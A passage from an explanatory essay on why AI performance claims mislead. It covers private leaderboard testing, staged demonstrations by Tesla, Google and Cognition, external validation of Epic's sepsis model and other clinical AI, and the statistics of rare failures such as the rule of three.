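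The two sides disagree more sharply about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and about 50 points from twenty, which are hard to reconcile. LMArena objected that the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive. The objection to the simulation is sound, and 11 points is a small lead, equivalent to winning about 52% of the votes. But new votes remove the bias only gradually if the old ones still count. If half the votes behind a score came before the selection and half came after, the score keeps about half of the original excess.

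LMArena said it would mark scores as provisional until a model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In the calculation for equal systems, picking the best of ten inflates the score about three quarters as much as picking the best of 27, so a developer could stay within the limit and keep most of the advantage.

Variants can also differ in quality. Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may be real. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, and a model that voters truly prefer deserves its higher score. A buyer would overestimate it only by assuming that a model these voters prefer will also suit the buyer's own work. Private entries can make that assumption less reliable, because they give developers more of the users' requests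 to train on. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that the test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters.

The operators also said that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. They added that Cohere, where several of the researchers worked, had tested nine variants. In an earlier reply, they had said that they publish only the score of the model a developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this misses the main point, which is that the developer can choose which model to release by its score. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently,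 including those of private variants. Readers could then see how many entries were tested to get a winning score and adjust the score themselves.

### Tesla, Gemini and Devin

Demonstrations give viewers even less information to correct for selection, because they usually come without a score. A system that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of producing at least one clean take in ten attempts. Editing raises the odds further. If a task has ten stages and the system completes each one 80% of the time, only 11% of continuous takes will succeed. A team that films each stage three times and joins the best clips will have a complete video 92% of the time.

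In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through California streets and parking. A caption said "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and added that the car was driving itself. Chief executive Elon Musk promoted the video with the words "Tesla drives itself". Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, required constant supervision, as the company told its customers.

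Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made its video promoting self-driving when he testified in a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash. He said the car had followed a route chosen in advance, with the help of a three-dimensional map. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and a car had hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. He also said the video did not show what a production car could do at the time. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, in a story carried by KSL as *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*.

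He said the team had meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system". The Drive reported that Musk had asked engineers to hard-code some features for the video, intending to bring some of them to production later. On this account, the video showed what the system might later do, but the caption described the car in the present tense. The testimony doesn't establish that anyone took over during the published drive, so an experimental car may well have completed that route once. Customers' cars had a different system and drove on roads Tesla had not prepared.

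On 6 December 2023, Google released a video in which its Gemini model appeared to watch a person's hands and talk with the person in real time. The YouTube description disclosed that Google had shortened the model's responses. Google later told the BBC that staff had instead shown Gemini still frames and typed their requests (*Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*).

The typed requests also contained help that viewers did not see. In the video, Gemini works out what a rubber duck is made of after the person squeezes it and remarks on the squeak, but Google staff had typed that the duck squeaked. Gemini also appears to invent a geography game, but staff had given it the rules and examples of a right and a wrong answer. In the Google blog post *How it's Made*, Chen (2023), a creative director at the company, describes showing the model two worked examples of a trick with a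 ball under three cups and a format for recording where the ball was. Chen adds that the model sometimes failed when the person swapped two empty cups.

Google maintained that the video was honest. Vice-president Sissie Hsiao called it "completely real" apart from the shortening (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" (The Decoder, 2023, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*). Like Tesla, he was describing the video as a picture of a future product. The outputs may all have been real, but they answered easier questions than the ones viewers thought they were hearing.

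The coding agent Devin is a more complicated case, because its maker published a success rate alongside the demonstrations. When Cognition launched Devin in March 2024, Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, presented videos of it building websites, fixing bugs and doing a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. The same post gave Devin's score on a quarter of the problems in the original SWE-bench: 13.86%, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. The score was impressive for its time, but it meant that Devin failed about six times out of seven. An agent with that success rate has a 78% chance of solving at least one of ten problems. It was the videos that caught on. Some people on social media declared that software engineering was dead as a career, as Palazzolo reported in *When Does 'Fake It Till You Make It' Just Become 'Faking It'?*

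Programmers soon criticized the Upwork video in detail. The customer had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing image-recognition models on a rented Amazon server. 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports that Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request, which left out the need for instructions, and told it to figure out the rest. One bug that Devin fixed in the video was in a file it had written itself. The developer Carl Brown did the job by hand in 36 minutes and estimated that Devin had spent six hours on it without succeeding. ITPro, in *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, repeated his findings in 2025 and noted that Cognition had not yet replied to its request for comment.

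By then, outsiders had tried Devin on their own work. A team at the research company Answer.AI spent a month giving it 20 tasks and listed every result in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). Devin succeeded on three, failed on 14 and gave inconclusive results on three. *Testing Devin* (2024), by an engineer at Liquid AI, reports one full and one partial success in ten tasks.

The Answer.AI team's tests of Devin began with two successes, including a program that copied data from one online service to another, and the team thought they were seeing the future. If they had stopped there and published, they would have unintentionally misled their readers. Even twenty tasks is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Several of the failures also involved programming tools that Answer.AI uses heavily but most companies don't,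 so Devin might have done better elsewhere.

These results describe an old version of Devin. In November 2025, Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reported that customers were accepting 67% of Devin's proposed code changes, up from 34% a year earlier. These figures come from the seller and count only proposed changes, not every task a customer attempted, so they can't be compared directly with Answer.AI's three in twenty. But Cognition also listed weaknesses that its launch videos had not shown, including trouble with vague instructions and with requirements that change halfway through a task.

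### Why developers select

The most obvious reason to stage a demonstration is to raise money. A young company often has to persuade investors before many customers have used its product, and a video is quick to make and easy to understand. Cognition announced its launch with $21 million in funding and a waiting list for customers, and a year later investors valued it at $4 billion, according to The Decoder. It is unclear how much its demonstration videos contributed to that valuation, and the product had improved in the meantime.

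Competition puts developers who don't select their best results at a disadvantage. Suppose one developer films a single attempt by an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, while a rival films ten attempts by an agent that succeeds only 20% of the time. The first developer has a 40% chance of having no success to show, and the rival has an 11% chance. Viewers who don't know how many attempts each made could easily prefer the worse agent. Similarly, on a benchmark, a company that tests ten equally good versions of a model whose true score is 60% and publishes the best result will report about 64.6% on average, which beats an honest single test of a 63% model. Google was under this kind of pressure in December 2023, when the BBC judged that Gemini's abilities were very similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-4 and that Google might already be playing catch-up.

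Demonstrations also help companies recruit. Google said it made the Gemini video "to inspire developers", the outside programmers who decide which company's model to build their products on. Engineers choosing an employer may also watch these videos.

Careful, honest teams also select their results, even without these motives. Before a demonstration, a team rehearses and fixes what goes wrong, which improves the product, but mostly on the rehearsed tasks. Suppose customers will use a system equally for 200 kinds of task, and it succeeds on 60% of attempts at each. The team rehearses ten of them and raises their success rate to 95%. An audience that sees only those ten will expect 95%, but customers will get 61.75% across all 200, less than two points better than before. This gap arises without anyone faking anything, and it may surprise the engineers as much as the customers, since the engineers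 have mostly watched the rehearsed tasks.

Engineers are more likely to look for a bug when a test score is surprisingly bad than when it is surprisingly good, so they fix more of the errors that lower scores than of those that raise them. They may also keep adjusting a model against the same test until the score looks right, after which the test is no longer an independent check.

### When a demonstration is good evidence

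One genuine, unaided success proves that a system can do a task, however many failures came before it. To judge its reliability, a buyer also needs to know the number of attempts. The table compares a system that succeeds 80% of the time with one that succeeds 20% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The last column is the first system's chance divided by the second's, which measures how strongly the result favours the better system.

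| What the developer did | Chance with the 80% system | Chance with the 20% system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced one attempt, which succeeded | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Made ten attempts and showed a success | Almost 100% | 89% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Announced five attempts, which all succeeded | 33% | 0.03% | 1,024 to 1 |

A clean take chosen from ten barely helps viewers tell the two systems apart, even though it looks exactly like the single announced attempt. Five announced attempts are strong evidence, but only about tasks like the ones shown. If the developer picked the tasks after rehearsing them, the result is weak evidence of how the system will perform on other people's work, so viewers also need to know who chose the tasks and when.

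Editing and human help matter because they change what the system appears to do. Speeding up a video is harmless if the viewer cares only about the result, but it hides whether the work took six hours or 36 minutes. Help with the wording of a request is fair if customers get the same help. Chen's post included many of the prompts for programmers to reuse, and those who did could fairly expect similar answers to similar pictures, but people could not expect the same from holding up a duck and talking. Developers should also state whether the system on screen is the one on sale. That disclosure would have changed how viewers understood Tesla's video more than any other.

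These facts have to appear where viewers will see them. Google published its account of the still frames and typed prompts on the same day as the video, and Cognition published its 13.86% score on the same page as its demonstrations. Neither disclosure kept people from overestimating the product, because the videos spread without it. An on-screen line giving the number of attempts, the cuts and the help would have stayed with the videos as they spread.

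Letting outsiders try the system is an even better check, because they bring tasks the developer hasn't rehearsed. Cognition at first gave only selected users access to Devin, and the Answer.AI team could find few detailed accounts from people who had used it. Cognition opened general access in December 2024, nine months after the videos.

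## Clinical AI outside the places where it was built

Medicine has long used the term "external validation" for testing a model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. Devin at first went without this kind of outside check. Clinical models often do worse in such tests, even when their developers measured them carefully on their own data.

### Why a model can do worse in a new hospital

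One reason is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury in the intensive care* (2025), a review, lists differences in patients, laboratory reference ranges, data coding and clinical routines as the usual causes. Suppose one hospital measures lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during severe illness, only when doctors suspect a serious infection, while another measures it in every patient who arrives. A model built at the first hospital may learn to treat any lactate result, whatever its value, as a warning sign, and it would then raise the alarm for every patient at the second.

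Some clinical models stay accurate on new groups of patients, but others don't. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a brain-scan model that was 96.4% accurate on its original data and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu, India. A model based on handwriting and movement scored about 82% in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people with and without the disease. When its developers tested it on a language group they had left out of the training data, it scored between 38% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

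A second reason is the labels, the "sick" and "healthy" marks a model learns from. Developers usually take them from hospital records, which show what doctors decided, treated and billed for. A model trained on these labels may learn to predict the doctors' decisions instead of the disease. It can then appear excellent when tested on old records without giving doctors any new information.

### What AUC measures

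Developers usually report a clinical model's performance as an AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who has the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose two sick patients score 9 and 4, and three healthy patients score 7, 3 and 1. There are six ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one. The sick patient scores higher in every pair except 4 and 7, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

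The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, so an AUC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of its alarms are right. A hospital still has to choose the score at which an alarm goes off, and three other numbers describe how well the alarm works at that score. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients who trigger an alarm. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who don't. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, and unlike the other two it depends directly on how common the condition is.

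### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the record-keeping software used in a large share of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from those records. Epic had built the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organizations, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. With the alarm set at a score of 6, the results were as follows (the paper gives the totals and the number of missed cases, and the other entries follow by subtraction):

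| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33% (843 of 2,552) and the specificity 83% (29,775 of 35,903). A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, but sepsis occurred in only about 7% of hospitalizations. Out of 1,000 hospitalizations, 70 involve sepsis and 930 don't. The model raises the alarm for 33% of the 70, which is 23, and for 17% of the 930, which is 158. Only 23 of 181 alarms are true, or about 13%. (The exact counts give 12%, because the true sepsis rate was 6.6%.) In general:

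share of true alarms = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the same sensitivity and specificity, a sepsis model's alarms would be correct 33% of the time on a ward where 20% of patients develop sepsis, but 4% of the time on a ward where 2% do. A hospital can't assume its share of correct alarms will match another hospital's unless its patients develop sepsis at the same rate.

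At Michigan, staff would have needed to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients every time the score passed 6, to find those who would develop sepsis within four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). Staff who get that many false alarms tend to start ignoring them, which is known as alert fatigue.

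Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical setup and skipped the tuning that a hospital should do first. It said a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, but was too low for ordinary doctors and nurses (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic is partly right, since a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But the model would then have missed even more than 67% of sepsis cases, and its AUC would have been the same, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The hospital's operations committee had chosen 6, which was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

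Epic and the researchers both cited the same 183 patients, who had sepsis, triggered an alarm and had not received antibiotics in time. Epic presented them as people the model would probably have helped, while the researchers pointed out that they were only 7% of all sepsis cases. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 38 for each patient it might have helped doctors treat sooner. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how quickly a nurse can rule out a false alarm and how much patients benefit from earlier treatment, and the study measured neither.

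### Predicting what doctors already suspected

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he attributed the gap in accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis cases and when they began. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of US public health agencies.

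The second choice matters more than it may seem. If doctors order antibiotics at noon and the model's score jumps at five past, a record search may count that as a successful prediction. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's apparent skill came this way. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations from 2018 to 2020 and calculated the AUC three times, cutting off the model's scores earlier each time:

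| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors first ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had placed orders suggesting they were already treating or investigating sepsis before the patient met the formal criteria. The model ranked patients no better than chance when it made predictions before any such order.

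The first row shows that, counted over the whole stay, the model did better at Michigan than Epic had claimed, so moving it to a new hospital can't fully explain the 0.63. Much of the gap came from testing the model on a harder and more useful task.

Some of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because less information is available early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used only facts such as vital signs, age and past visits. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, which suggests that only part of the decline came from relying on doctors' behaviour. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, and Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the data had encoded doctors' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection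 may be cribbing doctors'*, 2024).

### Nine hospitals

One hospital could be unusual, so a team from three universities examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, entirely below the range Epic reported.

The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. At the two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12%, the AUC was 0.54 and 0.56. At the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, it was 0.72. The match is imperfect, since one hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUC of only 0.60. A higher sepsis rate doesn't lower the AUC by itself, because the measure always compares a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* offers a likelier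 explanation, which is that sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other conditions of very sick patients. It suggests using such models mainly at hospitals with less severe cases. But sepsis is also rarer at those hospitals, which lowers the share of alarms that are correct.

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the independent tests of five Epic tools published up to August 2025:

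| Tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside tests | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Death within a period (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

All five differences are in the same direction, but they range from almost zero to about 0.15. The deterioration tool's reported figure held up, even though the tool comes from the same company as the sepsis model and uses the same kind of records. The gap for the end-of-life tool is partly due to which patients were studied. Two of its three outside studies covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they are all seriously ill. In the third, which covered 215,731 adults aged 65 or older, the AUC was 0.82. An AUC reported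 honestly for a broad population can therefore mislead a cancer clinic about how well the tool will rank its patients.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of the sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data, which addresses distribution shift. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to the meta-analysis by noting that most of the studies concerned first-generation models. But more than 100 organizations were still using the first version of the sepsis model in August 2025, while 95 had adopted the second.

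*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures were about right. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

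The rise from 0.63 to 0.82 or more overstates the improvement, however, because the new study included people who came to the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, the revised model had an AUC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among emergency patients admitted to the hospital. The fair comparison is between the two versions on the same patients. In the four-system study, the first version had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and the second had a higher AUC at every site.

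False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the revised model's alarms were true, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The threshold needed to catch 60% was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. The 60% also leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable that early. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there to about 42%, although doctors had evidently noticed many of them without the model.

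A model's measured accuracy on the same patients can change with how researchers score its predictions. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the revised model without local training on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston. They first gave each patient a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alarms for each true one. But half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so the model had few chances to raise a false alarm for them. When they instead evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the average AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each true one.

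Hospitals often mute repeat alarms to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alarm, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later true one. The model itself had not changed, so a hospital needs to test it with the alarm rules it plans to use.

The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUCs ranging from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition used to train the revised model counts a patient as a case only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, which excludes patients whose sepsis nobody recognized. Tests based on that definition therefore can't show whether the model finds patients whom doctors miss entirely. The four-system study also didn't measure whether the alarms save lives.

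### How large the drop usually is

Epic's model attracted attention because it did badly, so we can't generalize from it to other clinical models. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 image-reading algorithms published between 2015 and April 2021 whose developers had tested them on both internal and external data. Of the 86, 70 (81%) did worse on the external data. On a scale from 0 to 1, 42 of the 86 (49%) dropped by at least 0.05, and 21 (24%) dropped by at least 0.10.

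If only luck separated the two tests, about half of the algorithms would have improved, so a drop in 81% of them is good evidence of a systematic effect. Some of the drop may come from how developers choose a model rather than from distribution shift. If they keep the version with the best internal score, that score will fall on new data for the reason Smith and Winkler described, even if the new patients are just like the old ones. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies that predicted the size of the drop. They also warned that the external datasets were usually smaller and that unpublished results might look different.

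More recent reviews find similar or smaller drops. In the review of kidney-injury models, the AUC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1, though only a third of the studies had tested their models externally. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) found a smaller drop than expected, but warned that a model can have problems its AUC doesn't show. In a 2019 contest to predict sepsis, the entries' AUC fell only slightly at a new hospital. But they did worse there than a program that never made a prediction, on a score that rewarded timely warnings and penalized others.

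An average drop is also a poor guide to how a model will perform at a particular hospital. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), models tested only on internal data caught 92% of cases of lupus, an autoimmune disease, and models tested externally caught 90%. But the expected range for the next external result was 32% to 99%, so a hospital that assumed a two-point drop could be badly wrong.

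### Mammography software, old and new

An earlier tool, used in breast screening, also spread before anyone had tested it well in practice. Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for a radiologist to check, came into use in the United States in 1998. Early studies had shown it could mark many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. By the early 2010s, most American screening centres used it.

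Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, compared 43 centres, seven of which had adopted computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, with no clear gain in cancers found. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) studied digital mammograms from more than 320,000 women and found that radiologists had a sensitivity of 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it.

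Software can find most of the cancers a radiologist misses and still add little. Suppose a radiologist alone finds 80 of 100 cancers, and the software independently marks 80% of all cancers. It then marks 16 of the 20 that the radiologist missed, so together they could find 96. But most marks are false alarms, and the radiologist has learned to dismiss them. If the radiologist accepts only half of those 16 correct marks, the total is 88. If the radiologist also dismisses a quarter of the 16 cancers that they saw but the software left unmarked, the total falls to 84. The two 80% detection rates don't measure how often a radiologist will make either error.

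Newer software has done much better in tests that included the radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The software marked suspicious areas and rated each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% less reading work.

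Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In the trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference was too small to prove an improvement, but the result showed that the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers. The trial tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme, but it is strong evidence that clinical AI can deliver what its makers promise.

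### Medical chatbots and the people who use them

A chatbot that gives medical advice depends even more on its user, who has to decide what to mention, understand the reply and act on it. In a randomized trial from the University of Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

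Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Predicting users' performance from the models' own score would therefore have overestimated it by about 60 percentage points. The gap was smaller for choosing what to do, with the models alone right 56.3% of the time and their users less than 44.2%.

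In the transcripts, users often left out important symptoms, at least at first. The models usually mentioned a relevant condition at some point, but they also mentioned wrong ones, and users didn't reliably pick the right one. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

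The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people in real pain might describe them better or worse. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may close part of the gap by asking more of the questions a doctor would ask, but a higher score on written cases wouldn't show that they had. When the researchers replaced the human participants with AI programs that played patients, the programs did better than the people had, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would still expect too much of the system in real use.

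Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer product, soon after its launch, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes correctly but advised less urgent care than was needed in 52% of all emergency cases. This is a serious warning about the software, but no patients took part, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower. Real users may leave out the crucial symptom, or they may feel so ill that they go to hospital whatever the chatbot advises.

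Measuring the benefit of such an assistant requires a trial like those in Oxford and Sweden, which compares people who have the tool with people who have their usual alternative and scores their decisions or tracks their outcomes. Tests of the software alone are cheaper and can rule out a bad model early, but they can't show whether a good one will help.

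## Why early use reveals little about rare failures

Researchers at Michigan needed less than a year of records to measure how well the first Epic sepsis model performed, because it made thousands of mistakes in that time. Other failures are so rare that a system may run for months without one. A clean record over those months is good news, but it rules out much less than people tend to assume.

### The rule of three

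Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death.

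After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per 1,000 uses. If people then use the system a million times a day, the trial results are compatible with as many as 3,000 failures a day. A system that would fail about 690 times a day at that scale has an even chance of passing all 1,000 trials.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give an example from Smith's family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% using that figure, but 5.3% using the researchers' best estimate of the false-positive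 rate, 1 in 14,000. Treating the upper limit as an estimate made the test look worse than it probably was, and made the child's risk look about a third as large.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2013, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives this distance by dividing 3 by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Google's test fleet, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

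Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would usually fail this test, since it would average 1.5 deaths over the distance and have only a 22% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock found that a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, and 215 billion miles if it is 5% safer.

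Less serious events are more common, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough to show that self-driving cars match that rate. For reported crashes, 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough. A developer may therefore have sound evidence of fewer crashes many years before anyone has sound evidence about deaths. If the developer then announces that its cars are "safer", listeners can easily assume the claim also covers deaths.

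### What a clean record assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same task usually aren't independent. If testers give an AI agent 100 requests ten times each, and it handles each request the same way every time, they have only 100 independent trials, and the bound on the failure rate is 3%, not 0.3%.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Waymo notes on its public safety data page that the cities where it now operates get no appreciable snowfall. Even an excellent record there would give almost no information about how its cars would drive in a Minnesota winter.

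Finally, the system must stay the same, but every software update changes it. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but its maker releases new software after every 25 million. The fleet drove the first 250 million miles on older versions that no longer run in any car. The last 25 million miles alone show only that the current software's death rate is below about 12 per 100 million miles, or 11 times the human rate.

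Those miles still provide some evidence, because a new release usually behaves like the previous one in most situations. Waymo pools every release in its statistics, arguing that smaller portions would be too small to analyse and that most of its miles are recent. Pooling is reasonable if updates rarely make anything worse. But if an update introduced a fault that killed someone every 50 million miles, it would barely show in a pooled record for months. A firm that tests an agent built on one language model and later switches to another has the same problem, often with a larger change between versions.

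### The long tail

Many different rare hazards are harder to deal with than one common hazard, even if they cause the same number of failures. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of hazard that a driverless car can't handle, such as a loose horse or a mattress falling off a truck, and it meets each kind once in a million trips. It would fail once in every 1,000 trips.

In 10,000 test trips, the car fails about ten times, almost always on ten different kinds of hazard. If the engineers fix all ten perfectly, 990 of the 1,000 kinds and 99% of the risk remain. At a million trips a day, the car would fail 990 times a day instead of 1,000. Finding half of the kinds would take about 690,000 trips, and finding 90% would take about 2.3 million.

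Now suppose that one kind of hazard, which the car meets once in 1,000 trips, causes all the failures. The same 10,000 trips would again produce about ten failures, but one fix would remove the entire risk.

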